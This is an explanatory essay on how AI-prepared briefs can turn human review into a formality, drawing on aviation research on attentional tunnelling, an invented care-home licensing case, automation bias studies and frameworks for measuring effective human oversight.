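# Cognitive tunnelling in AI-prepared decisions: how polished preparation can make human review a formality

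## What cognitive tunnelling is, and how AI prepares a decision

Cognitive tunnelling means staying with one source of information, hypothesis or task for longer than is wise, given what the person is neglecting. The idea comes from aviation psychology, where it helps explain why trained pilots sometimes miss warnings and obstacles they could have seen or heard. A similar problem can arise wherever an AI system prepares a decision for a person to make. The system selects and summarises the evidence, lists the options and recommends one. A human reviewer can then approve, change or reject what the system prepared. A reviewer who tunnels stays within the prepared material, and the review may then be purely formal, meaning that errors in the preparation would not have changed the approval.

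### An invented case: the care home

In an invented case, a council officer must decide whether to withdraw a care home's licence. The file contains 400 pages of inspection reports, medication charts, complaints from families and letters from the home's manager. An AI system has processed all of it and produced a three-page brief. The main finding is that the home repeatedly failed to give residents their medicines. The brief also contains three options (withdraw the licence, let the home continue under conditions, or take no action) and a recommendation to withdraw the licence.

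The brief leaves out a short report by a visiting nurse. She compared the medication charts with the stock left in the medicine cupboard and concluded that staff had given most of the supposedly missed doses but failed to sign for them. If she is right, the home has a record-keeping problem, which might justify conditions but is a poor reason to close the home and move thirty frail people elsewhere.

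The officer has the brief on the screen, the full file one click away, and the legal power to decide either way. Nobody acted in bad faith. A three-page brief of a 400-page file leaves out nearly everything, whoever writes it.

### The stages of preparation

Preparation is everything that happens before the reviewer decides. It has six stages, and the reviewer's chance of correcting a mistake varies considerably from stage to stage.

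Preparation begins with gathering information. The system searched the council's records under the home's current name, so it missed anything a colleague had filed under the previous owner's name. It also missed the telephone call that nobody wrote up. The officer can still ring the inspector, ask the home for its stock records or visit, but a brief built from a file doesn't show what the file lacks.

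Next the system selects the passages it will use. It leaves out the nurse's report, perhaps because the report has a vague title and shares few words with the inspectors' reports. The report is still in the file at page 312, and the officer can put it back, but finding it means reading the whole file or searching for something specific. The officer might search for whether anyone checked the charts against the stock, but nothing in the brief prompts that question.

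Summarising changes the meaning of the selected passages. The inspectors wrote that 37 of about 900 chart entries were blank, and that they could not tell whether the residents had received those doses. In the brief, this became "37 missed doses". This is an example of qualification attrition, the loss of caveats, assumptions and dissent as people or systems condense an analysis and pass it on. The officer is in a better position here, because the brief gives a page reference and comparing the sentence with its source takes a few minutes.

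Framing is presenting the same facts in a way that favours one conclusion. "37 gaps in six weeks" and "staff signed for 96 per cent of doses" describe the same charts. If the brief includes the total of 900 doses, an officer can work out either figure from the other without opening the file. If the total is missing, the officer first has to notice that the count means little without it.

The brief then lists three options. It omits a fourth, which is to wait two weeks and send in a pharmacist to audit the medicines. The officer is free to add it, but thinking of it depends more on experience of similar cases than on access to documents, so an officer who is new to the work may treat the list as complete.

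The recommendation comes last and is the easiest part to refuse, because the officer's legal authority applies at exactly this point and disagreeing requires only a different judgement of the same material. An officer who thinks closure too harsh and chooses conditions instead appears to decide independently, but has still based the decision on 37 missed doses. The officer has the same formal power to make corrections at every stage. In practice, that power is weaker at earlier stages, because nobody can correct an omission without some reason to suspect it.

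### Tunnelling in the cockpit

The psychologist Christopher Wickens gave the standard definition, which *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) quotes in full. A person tunnels by attending to "a particular channel of information, diagnostic hypothesis, or task goal" for longer than is optimal. Someone fixed on a channel misses events on other channels, someone fixed on a hypothesis fails to consider rival ones, and someone fixed on a task leaves other tasks undone. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) reviews the conditions that produce tunnelling in pilots.

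Wickens judges "longer than optimal" by the expected harm of neglecting other things. Concentration becomes tunnelling only when the chance that something important is happening elsewhere, weighted by the harm of missing it, outweighs the benefit of continuing to look at the same thing. A pilot may sensibly watch one instrument for ten seconds in calm cruise, but doing so just before landing may be reckless. Similarly, an officer may be able to rely on a brief about a parking permit but need to look beyond an equally good one about a care home. A bad outcome alone does not prove tunnelling, because judging that also requires some idea of how often such briefs omit something important.

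The best-known accident is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines flight in the Florida Everglades. The crew were trying to diagnose a landing gear problem and did not respond to an audible alert as the aircraft descended. The chapter *Executive Control*, in the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, calls this "cognitive tunneling" and attributes it to troubleshooting, which absorbs people. The chapter gives two other sources of tunnelling, which are interest in a task and immersive three-dimensional displays. On interest, it cites studies of drivers on the telephone, which tended to find that real conversations were more disruptive than duller tasks that imitated their mental demands.

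Displays matter most for the comparison with AI because a display, like a brief, is prepared for the person in charge. Two kinds recur in the experiments. A head-up display projects flight information onto a transparent surface in the pilot's forward view, so the pilot does not have to look down. A highway-in-the-sky display, also called a tunnel display, shows the route on a cockpit screen as a three-dimensional path to follow.

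Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, put eight airline pilots in a Boeing 727 simulator. Each flew 18 approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments, in poor visibility, turbulence and wind shear. The experimenters included an unexpected obstacle on the runway. With the head-up display, two of the eight pilots never saw it, and the average response took 4.13 seconds, compared with 1.75 seconds with conventional instruments. Yet the pilots followed the flight path more accurately with the head-up display in every condition. Eight pilots are too few to yield a reliable miss rate, but the display improved performance on the task it was built for, and pilots did worse with it only when something happened that it did not show.

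Later experiments give firmer estimates of how often pilots miss unexpected events. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) pooled 25 simulator studies in which pilots met an unexpected event, such as another aircraft on the runway, a radio tower near the flight path or a warning light on the panel. They added up the events and misses across studies, so larger studies counted for more, and found that pilots missed 32 per cent of the events.

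| Comparison | Miss rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly surprising events outside the aircraft | 55% with a highway-in-the-sky display | 33% without |
| Events outside the aircraft | 36% with a head-up display | 27% without |
| Events outside the aircraft | 50% when the event was the first or only one | 23% when an earlier one had already occurred |

For events inside the cockpit, the head-up display made no reliable difference. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the pooled data. The studies all took place in simulators, and the comparisons overlap. Many of the flights with a first, wholly surprising event also used a highway-in-the-sky display, which probably inflates the 50 per cent figure, and so did some of the flights without a head-up display. This last problem does not affect the first row of the table, which is the most direct evidence here that a compelling display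 can draw attention away from the world outside it.

One experiment suggests the opposite. Iani and Wickens (2007), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, had forty pilots fly three simulated approaches, half with a tunnel display and half with the same guidance as text commands. On the last approach, a storm on the navigation map changed direction, too slowly for the eye to catch the moment of change. When asked afterwards, 60 per cent of the pilots with the tunnel display said they had noticed the change, against 20 per cent of the others. The tunnel-display pilots also stayed closer to the flight path, deviating by about 15 metres on average, against 203 metres for the others. Iani and Wickens concluded that fears about the tunnel display may be exaggerated.

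The two results can be reconciled, because the storm map was in the corner of the same screen as the tunnel, while the runway obstacles were outside the window. The easy guidance plausibly left the pilots with spare attention, which they gave to the rest of the display. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it had only five pilots in each combination of conditions and measured noticing by what they remembered. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every polished display or brief is harmful. Good preparation can help people understand what it contains and still leave them worse at noticing what it omits.

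### From the cockpit to the written brief

None of these experiments involved a written brief or a modern AI system, so the comparison here is an argument by analogy. The pilots with head-up displays flew better by the ordinary measure, and their weakness showed only when experimenters staged a rare event. A council that judged its AI briefs by speed, clarity and its officers' satisfaction could likewise record steady gains and learn nothing about reports the briefs had omitted.

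The effect of expectation may also carry over from the cockpit to the office. If pilots look harder once something has gone wrong, an officer who has found a serious omission in the system's work may search the next file more carefully than one who never has. This is a hypothesis for offices to test, because the cockpit figures don't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of the display.

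Wickens and colleagues also built a computer model of where pilots look, based on four influences. Pilots are more likely to look at a location if it stands out, if they expect something to happen there, or if missing it would have serious consequences, and less likely if looking there takes more effort. Nearly all of these influences make the officer less likely to look for the nurse's report. The report is not in the brief, so it does not stand out; the officer has no reason to expect it, and finding it may take hours. Its importance is the only reason to look, and the officer does not know how important it is.

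The pilot's case and the officer's differ at least as much as they resemble each other. A pilot's tunnelling happens within seconds and concerns where the pilot looks. In the model, an event counts as missed if the simulated eye has not reached it within 7.5 seconds, a limit the researchers chose mainly because it fitted the data. The officer has an afternoon, perhaps a week, and can stop, go back and phone someone. The miss rates from the simulator therefore cannot be used to estimate how many officers would overlook the nurse.

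The two cases also differ in whether the missed information is visible. The pilot could have seen the obstacle on the runway by looking up, but the officer cannot find a report that was left out of the three pages, however carefully they read them. The officer's tunnelling shows in the questions they ask, so an eye-tracker would not detect it if they read every line of the brief carefully.

For this reason, it helps to distinguish Wickens's three objects of attention. In the care-home case, the channel is the brief, the hypothesis is that residents went without their medicines, and the task is to choose among three options. Opening the full file breaks the fixation on the channel, but it does not help much if the officer then searches only for further missed doses, because the officer is still fixed on the hypothesis. Disagreeing with the recommendation does not guarantee protection either.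 Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, describe simulator experiments in which operators conflicted with an automated system and became so absorbed in resolving the conflict that they neglected visual and auditory alarms. An officer who spends the afternoon arguing with the recommendation could overlook the nurse in much the same way.

### A borrowed term and its neighbours

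The term "cognitive tunnelling" comes from research on attention, and applying it to AI-prepared decisions is not yet standard. Attention researchers themselves use several names. *Executive Control* uses "cognitive" where Wickens's 2005 paper uses "attentional", and a doctoral dissertation, *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* (2025), treats the two adjectives as interchangeable. Begault and colleagues also list "cognitive fixation" and "cognitive capture". The narrow meaning is still in use. In *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy*, Grivel, Berthelot and colleagues (2024) describe tunnelling as a state in which pilots cannot detect visual alarms because they are concentrating on their task.

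Researchers who study how people use automated advice write more often of automation bias, complacency, overreliance or anchoring (the influence of a first answer on later judgements) than of cognitive tunnelling. Wickens linked one of these to tunnelling, counting complacency caused by automation among the conditions that create it.

Researchers have run many experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error in a single decision. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation, as the officer does by withdrawing the licence because the brief recommends it. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out, as the officer does by never learning of the nurse's report.

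Automation bias and tunnelling overlap but are not the same. The crew over the Everglades tunnelled on a fault they were investigating themselves, with no automated recommendation to follow. An officer who signs the brief unread shows pure automation bias but hardly any tunnelling, because the officer hasn't paid attention to any of it. The harder case is the conscientious officer who studies all three pages, checks the page references, weighs the options and approves, but never asks what the other 397 pages contain.

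## When a reviewer decides in form but not in practice

The conscientious officer may spend an hour on the care-home brief without affecting the outcome. If they would have approved the brief even if it had been wrong, their review was a formality.

### The counterfactual test

This test is counterfactual, meaning it concerns a situation that may never have occurred. The imagined error has to matter to the decision. A wrong postcode in the brief should not affect the outcome, and an officer who overlooks it has done no harm. But an officer who knew about the nurse's report might well decide the other way.

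Whether a review is more than a formality also depends on the kind of error. An officer who visited the home last year might notice at once that the brief gives the wrong number of residents, but still approve a brief that leaves out the nurse.

In an effective review, the outcome depends on the reviewer's own assessment, so the reviewer is more likely to reject errors than correct work. It is therefore not enough that the officer would have rejected a wrong recommendation, because an officer who refuses every closure would do that and would also reject a correct recommendation to close a home.

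The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, makes a similar distinction in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves decisions, in contrast to a "merely procedural formality". It adds that if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated.

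A single missed error does not prove that a review was only a formality. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer's filing cited court decisions that did not exist. Neither the lawyer nor the trial court caught the error, and the trial court relied on those decisions in an order that an appeal court later vacated. But even a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten will sometimes miss one, so applying the test requires knowing how a reviewer responds to many errors.

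### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that human oversight of an AI system is effective in reducing its risks if and only if the person overseeing it meets four conditions.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The care-home officer has it, because the law lets them withdraw the licence, impose conditions or do nothing. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The officer would have only a pseudo-option if a manager reversed every refusal.

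The officer lacks epistemic access, which means sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it. The officer can open the full file with one click, but being able to look something up is different from knowing it. The knowledge doesn't have to be complete. An officer who had never heard of the nurse, but knew that blank entries on medication charts often mean missing signatures, would at least have a reason to search the file.

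Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can undermine it, and so can work too dull for anyone to concentrate on. An officer reading the fortieth brief of the week may intend to open the file and never do so.

A reviewer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their proper weight. An officer who mainly wants to clear the queue lacks them. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can help or hurt. People who have to justify their decisions may take more care, but someone who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand.

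On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Awkwardly, this means that the care home officer who signs the decision is not fully responsible for missing the risk if they knew too little to see it. One could reply that an officer who had a free afternoon and could open the file with one click is responsible for not looking. The four conditions do not settle this, because how much knowledge is sufficient depends on the context. Sterz and colleagues left "sufficient" vague on purpose so that the conditions would fit many kinds of work, but two auditors could apply them to the same officer and disagree.

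Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. Finding out whether a review fails requires looking at such outcomes. If it does fail, the four conditions help to explain why and identify what to repair.

### How much a reviewer's answer can change

A reviewer's influence also depends on the design of the process. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify designs using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. They start from the oracle machine, a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer. The program represents the software and the workflow around it, and the outside source represents the human. The designers control when the program consults the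 human and how it uses the answer, but not the answer itself.

The number of real queries among these questions is what matters. A question is a real query if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. A box that the officer must tick to reach the next screen is not a real query, because there is only one way forward. Chiodo and colleagues also exclude the option of stopping the process altogether.

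In the table, *x* is the case, *g* and *q* are computations by the machine, and *h* is the human, who turns a question into an answer.

| Design | Real queries | Output | Care-home version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | *g(x)*, unless the human stops it | The officer accepts or blocks a single recommendation |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | *h(q(x))* | The officer chooses among three options |
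| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | Depends on a chain of questions and answers | The system asks the officer what to investigate, searches again and returns with new questions |

Endpoint action corresponds to what mathematicians call a many-one reduction, and involved interaction to a Turing reduction. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the designs with a route planner. It can propose one route to accept or reject, or offer several to choose from. In the involved version, the driver says "I want to visit my sibling". The planner then asks about dates, luggage and companions, with each question depending on earlier answers, and may end up suggesting the train.

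In endpoint action, the human responds to *q(x)*, the prepared question, and never to *x*, the case itself. Two care homes might have almost identical files, except that in one the nurse reports that staff gave the doses but did not sign for them, and in the other she reports that the doses were missed. If the system leaves her report out of both briefs, the briefs are the same, so *q(x) = q(x′)* and therefore *h(q(x)) = h(q(x′))*. The officer gives the same answer in both cases, however intelligent or careful they are. An inconsistent officer might answer differently on different days, but not because of anything the nurse wrote. The officer can tell the cases apart only by going beyond the brief.

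The classification also helps expose involvement that is only for show, because an auditor can ask which of the reviewer's answers could change the outcome. It is less useful for judging what people can manage in practice. Chiodo and colleagues note that 20 yes-or-no questions fixed in advance are formally equivalent to a single choice from 2<sup>20</sup> (just over a million) options. A person can answer 20 questions but cannot read a list of over a million options.

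The formalism covers what the reviewer's answer could change, but not how the reviewer reaches it. An officer who always picks the recommended option still faces a real query, so a review can involve endpoint action and still be a formality. The label "trivial monitoring" also suits a route planner better than a licensing decision. In the model, a stopped process has no output, but blocking the withdrawal of a licence leaves the home open, which is a substantive outcome for the people who live there.

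Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the human more chances to intervene and shows more of the machine's intermediate steps. They support this with theory and case studies but do not compare error rates across the designs. They also acknowledge that long exchanges can tire people and hide superficial engagement, and that responsibility becomes harder to assign when human and machine contributions are hard to separate.

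### Why the override rate proves little

An organisation that wants evidence of real review can easily measure the override rate, which is the share of all cases in which the reviewer departs from the AI's recommendation. But this rate is weak evidence of whether the review is effective, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Two reviewers each override 30 of the 1,000. One chooses which to override by reading the cases with some skill, and the other chooses at random. The figures for the random reviewer are averages.

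| | Skilled reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 50) | 25 | 1.5 |
| Correct recommendations rejected (of 950) | 5 | 28.5 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 3% |
| False override rate | about 0.5% | 3% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 30 | 77 |

The detection rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false override rate is the share of its correct ones that the reviewer rejects. The last row assumes that rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision and rejecting a correct one leads to a wrong decision. Without a reviewer, there would be 50 wrong decisions. The skilled reviewer reduces them to 30, and the random reviewer increases them to 77.

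The reason is visible in the formula. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false override rate, then:

override rate = *pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*

When 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who overrides 3 per cent of all recommendations may be catching anywhere from none to 60 per cent of the errors. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 would be wrong and the reviewer would override 30. The detection rate is zero if all 30 were correct and 60 per cent if all 30 were wrong.

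Researchers often call accepting a wrong recommendation over-reliance and rejecting a correct one under-reliance, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) approaches oversight through signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to raise an alarm. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may only increase their readiness, so that they reject more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones without getting any better at telling them apart.

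*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) puts a similar distinction into mathematical form. It separates two losses, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and one from following it in the wrong cases. The invented numbers can illustrate this in simplified form. A reviewer who spent all 30 overrides on errors would still leave 20 wrong decisions, because 30 overrides are too few. The skilled reviewer leaves ten more and the random reviewer 57 more, because they chose the wrong cases to override. Guo and colleagues use the best result someone could expect from the information available as their benchmark, which is more realistic than perfect knowledge.

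Their measure also requires recording the reviewer's own judgement before they see the AI's answer, because it counts only cases in which the two differ. Without that record, a researcher cannot tell whether a reviewer who agrees with the AI followed it or had already reached the same conclusion.

Outside an experiment, the main difficulty is knowing which recommendations were wrong, because an agency's records show the 30 overrides but not the 50 errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking oversight. A checklist can easily confirm that the reviewer has had training and that a stop button exists, but not that the reviewer catches errors. Studies that give reviewers faulty outputs can measure how well they catch errors, but these take time and expertise, and their results may not carry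 over to another setting. For some questions, such as whether an output is fair, there may be no agreed right answer.

### An accidental test of child-welfare screening

A software fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced something close to the counterfactual test in real work. Call workers there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a statistical tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also marked the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home as "mandatory" investigations, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. The fault fed wrong data into the tool, so it showed workers some incorrect scores.

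De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers sent 66 per cent of marked cases for investigation, but only 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. The difference was larger when the tool showed too low a score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the share sent for investigation was almost 60 per cent when the true score was higher, and around 30 per cent otherwise.

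By this measure the review was effective, although workers still followed more than half of the mistaken marks. However, a "mistaken" mark here is one the tool would not have given with the right data, so it could still have been right about the child. The workers were also supposed to consider things the score did not cover, so rejecting a correct mark was not necessarily an error.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers heard the calls, could look up the underlying records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. In the notation above, the workers could see much of *x* as well as *q(x)*. Because the study used past decisions, it could not separate the effects of these advantages.

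### Hard cases for the definition

If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 999 times. A careless reviewer who approves everything except for one misguided objection also agrees 999 times. Checking past cases may not tell the two apart, because a sample of 500 has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no errors. They still differ on the counterfactual test, because only the perfect reviewer would have disagreed more often if the system had been wrong more often. Someone would probably have to plant errors to find out which reviewer is which.

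Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with a dependable system, because the reviewer can then reasonably attend to other work. Yet even small error rates add up in a hospital that produces many thousands of clinical summaries. *Flow-by-Flow* cites rates of 1.47 per cent for invented content and 3.45 per cent for omissions in summaries written by language models, which are low enough to escape notice one summary at a time.

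The rare-error case also shows that effective review is not always worth having. Suppose the skilled reviewer from the example, with a detection rate of 50 per cent and a false override rate of about 0.5 per cent, checks 2,000 recommendations from this more reliable system. On average the reviewer catches one of the two errors and wrongly rejects about ten correct recommendations. This review meets the definition of effective, because the reviewer is far more likely to reject an error than a correct recommendation, but it adds more mistakes than it removes. It could still be justified if a missed error does more than ten times as much harm as a false override.

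An expert can make a real decision in seconds. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when someone hits a stop button by reflex because a factory robot is about to injure a worker. Similarly, an experienced inspector might glance at the care-home brief, see that all 37 blank entries come from the same night shift, and suspect one forgetful member of staff. But the inspector can respond this quickly only to errors that leave some trace in the brief, and even an expert can't work out in ten seconds what is on page 312. Very short review times are therefore good evidence that a review was only a formality when catching the error would have required reading the file.

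The remaining case is a reviewer who sees the error but has no power to act. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Even formal authority may not be enough. Advisers in Poland's public employment services could officially override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

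A reviewer who lacks authority may understand the case perfectly, but the review is still formal by the definition because errors make no difference to the outcome. Tunnelling is therefore only one cause of formal review, and training this reviewer to notice more would not help. An objection can still matter if it reaches someone who can act on it. Gaube and colleagues describe layered oversight, where a radiologist might correct individual reports and also alert colleagues who can suspend the AI tool. The counterfactual test then applies to the whole organisation.

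### Why approval might not depend on judgement

Lack of power explains some formal review, but the more troubling possibility is that approval fails to depend on judgement even when reviewers have authority and mean well. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Preparation fixes what the reviewer sees.
2. Reviewers do not notice what is missing, and a finished file ends their search.
3. A proposed answer replaces their own reasoning.
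4. Working conditions do not correct this.

Therefore, approval often fails to depend on the reviewer's judgement.

Each premise describes a tendency, so the conclusion is at best probable, and how often it holds depends on how strong the tendencies are. The premises also explain different errors. Selection and a finished look explain why the care-home officer misses the nurse's report, while a ready-made recommendation may make checking the 37 missed doses seem unnecessary. The premise about working conditions answers the objection that a sensible employer would give reviewers enough time, training and authority to overcome these tendencies. An employer can also do more to make this premise false than any of the others.

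*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related claim that a person may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes their judgement by redistributing attention, confidence and responsibility. The paper draws on earlier research for this claim, so it is not independent evidence for the premises.

Some findings count against the argument. In Allegheny County, the score did not determine what workers saw, and they corrected some of its errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines cases that a court decides because the defendant has not responded. In a simulated court, reviewers who received AI recommendations with citations to the case file were 6.0 per cent more accurate and over 25 per cent faster. Preparation can evidently improve review. However, an average gain does not establish that reviewers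 are good at detecting the assistant's errors, because reviewers who simply follow a mostly correct assistant will also become more accurate.

The same researchers audited 188 California debt collection cases that had ended in default judgments. They found defects requiring amendment in 32 per cent and major defects that should have prevented judgment in 4 per cent. Review without an AI assistant can also let many errors through, so assessing AI preparation fairly requires comparing it with the review it replaces.

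In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on judges and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges generally let a proposed answer replace their own reasoning. But judges who ignored good and bad advice alike would also show little effect, so the finding does not show that judges catch errors. Judges given a risk score also still have the rest of the case file to read, whereas the care-home officer may read the brief instead of the file.

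## Selection and framing: what the reviewer never sees

The argument that approval often does not depend on judgement starts from the premise that preparation fixes what the reviewer sees. This premise is more plausible if it means that reviewers seldom look beyond what the preparer gave them and make too little allowance for what may be missing. Taken literally, it is too strong, because the care-home officer can open the full file at any time.

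Preparation can narrow the officer's view by leaving out evidence, describing evidence in a favourable or unfavourable light, and limiting the options. The care-home brief does all three. It omits the nurse's report, counts the gaps in the charts without giving the percentage of doses that staff signed for, and leaves the two-week wait for a pharmacist's audit off the list of options. An officer who corrected the brief's plain mistake, "37 missed doses", would still have no nurse's report, no percentage and no audit option, because a brief can mislead in these ways even when every sentence in it is true.

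The repairs differ too. Restoring the nurse's report gives the officer a new fact. Replacing the count with a percentage adds no information for anyone who can do the sum, though it may change how bad the home looks. Adding the audit to the choice between closure and conditions leaves the facts alone but changes the officer's question from how serious the failures were to whether anyone knows that they happened.

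The omissions also reinforce each other. Once the brief presents the missed doses as established fact, an audit looks like a waste of two weeks. With no audit on the list of options, nothing prompts the officer to question that claim.

### Conclusions travel and evidence stays behind

The organisation theorists March and Simon described this problem in *Organizations* (1958), where they coined the term "uncertainty absorption". Someone absorbs uncertainty by drawing conclusions from evidence and passing on only the conclusions. An inspector does this by finding blank chart entries and reporting "poor management of medicines". The next person cannot reweigh the entries and has little to go on except how far they trust the inspector.

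People close to the evidence therefore have influence that the organisation chart doesn't show, because everyone above them relies on their account of the facts. Organisations need this reliance, since managers who rechecked all the evidence would never reach a decision. But it means that someone without the authority to make a decision may settle a doubt on which it depends, perhaps without noticing.

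The idea has remained influential despite limited testing. Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues reviewed the book's influence on management research and found that its concepts still resonate, largely because scholars from different schools can each find something useful in them. Such wide use is weak evidence that the concepts are true.

In 1958 the evidence stayed behind partly because carrying it upstairs was impractical, whereas an AI brief can link every sentence to a page of the evidence. These links help an officer check what the system selected. They do not help the officer find the nurse's report, because the brief has no links to passages the system did not use.

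### One caveat through four summaries

Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, applies a related idea to AI. Hill imagines an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive who approves the recommendation. Everyone does competent work, but the decision may lack adequate grounds because assumptions and doubts disappeared between stages.

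Hill proposes the term "qualification attrition" for the loss of a claim's caveats, including the record of where the claim came from. In Hill's example, an analyst finds, with only moderate confidence, that one option performs best if demand stays high enough and a particular supplier remains available. By the end, the option is described only as "optimal".

The inspectors' caveat in the care-home case could disappear in the same way. The table adds to this invented case the system's working notes and the reason it gives for the recommendation.

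| Stage | Wording | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' report | 37 of about 900 chart entries were blank. We could not tell whether residents had received these doses. | Nothing yet |
| First summary: the system's notes | 37 of about 900 doses have no record of being given. | The inspectors' statement that they did not know |
| Second summary: the body of the brief | 37 missed doses | The total, and the difference between an unrecorded dose and a missed one |
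| Third summary: the main finding | The home repeatedly failed to give residents their medicines. | The number |
| Fourth summary: the reason for the recommendation | Residents are at risk if the home stays open. | The medicines, and with them any obvious way to check the claim |

Someone who compares each line only with the line above might accept most of these steps as fair shortening. The second summary contains an outright error, but even that looks minor to a checker who has only the system's notes. Anyone who reads the inspectors' report, however, can see at once that it does not support the main finding. A reviewer therefore has to check a summary against the original, because a series of small changes that each seem reasonable can lead to an unsupported conclusion.

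Hill uses a separate term for the result, the formation–authorisation gap. This is the difference between the grounds a sound decision needs and the grounds the person with authority can access, understand and challenge. The gap depends on who is deciding. An officer who went on the inspection would remember the inspectors' doubt, so the same brief would leave that officer with a smaller gap than it would leave a colleague who had never seen the home.

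Shortening does not have to cause attrition. Hill points out that a very short summary can keep the important qualifications and a long report can bury them. Lack of space may explain why the brief omits most of the 400 pages, but not why it omits "37 of 900 entries blank, doses possibly given", which takes eight words. The gap also differs from the familiar problem that nobody can see how an AI system reached its answer. Someone can still delete the caveats from the output of a system whose answers are well explained, and the gap may be small even for a system nobody understands, if its known limits and test results reach the person who decides.

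All of this is theory, and Hill reports no data. Hill says the concept would add little if a larger gap did not make ill-founded decisions more likely after researchers controlled for the difficulty of the task, the quality of the analysis and how sensibly people relied on it. Hill suggests experiments that keep the analysis identical while varying the provenance of claims, independent challenge, the right to intervene and whether the caveats survive into the final version.

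Such experiments would have to deal with hindsight. An auditor who knows about the nurse will call the inspectors' doubt important, but whoever prepared the brief had hundreds of doubts to choose from. Hill recommends setting the criteria for a good decision before looking at the results, and experimenters would also have to decide by then which qualifications count as important.

### Readers who know they have heard one side

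Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people discount evidence they know to be one-sided. If they do, warning the officer that the brief is selective could solve much of this problem.

In the main experiment, about 140 students at San Jose State University each read a neutral paragraph of background on six short legal disputes. One group also read the arguments of both sides, while the others read one side's arguments or none, depending on the case. All of them estimated how many of 20 people who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff. For every case, the partly informed students were reminded in the instructions that those 20 people had seen more than they had.

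One-sided arguments swayed the students despite the reminders. Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments expected 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, those who had read only the defendant's expected 9.5, and those who had read both expected 11.3. The students also gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the right number. This range was slightly narrower after one-sided arguments (10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1), so students who knew less were a little more confident. Their extra confidence was unjustified, because students who had seen only the plaintiff's side made less accurate estimates than the fully informed group, and those who had seen only the defendant's side were about as accurate.

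Brenner and colleagues then showed 203 other students videos of actors arguing two of the disputes as lawyers. The difference between the two one-sided groups grew to almost five votes out of 20. The choice of disputes accounts for part of the increase, because the same two had already produced a difference of about 3.6 votes when presented in writing.

In the first experiment, the bias was largest in evenly balanced disputes, where both sides had strong arguments, and small where the 20 readers were nearly unanimous. If this pattern holds for officials, a one-sided brief does the most damage in close cases, where an organisation most needs a reviewer.

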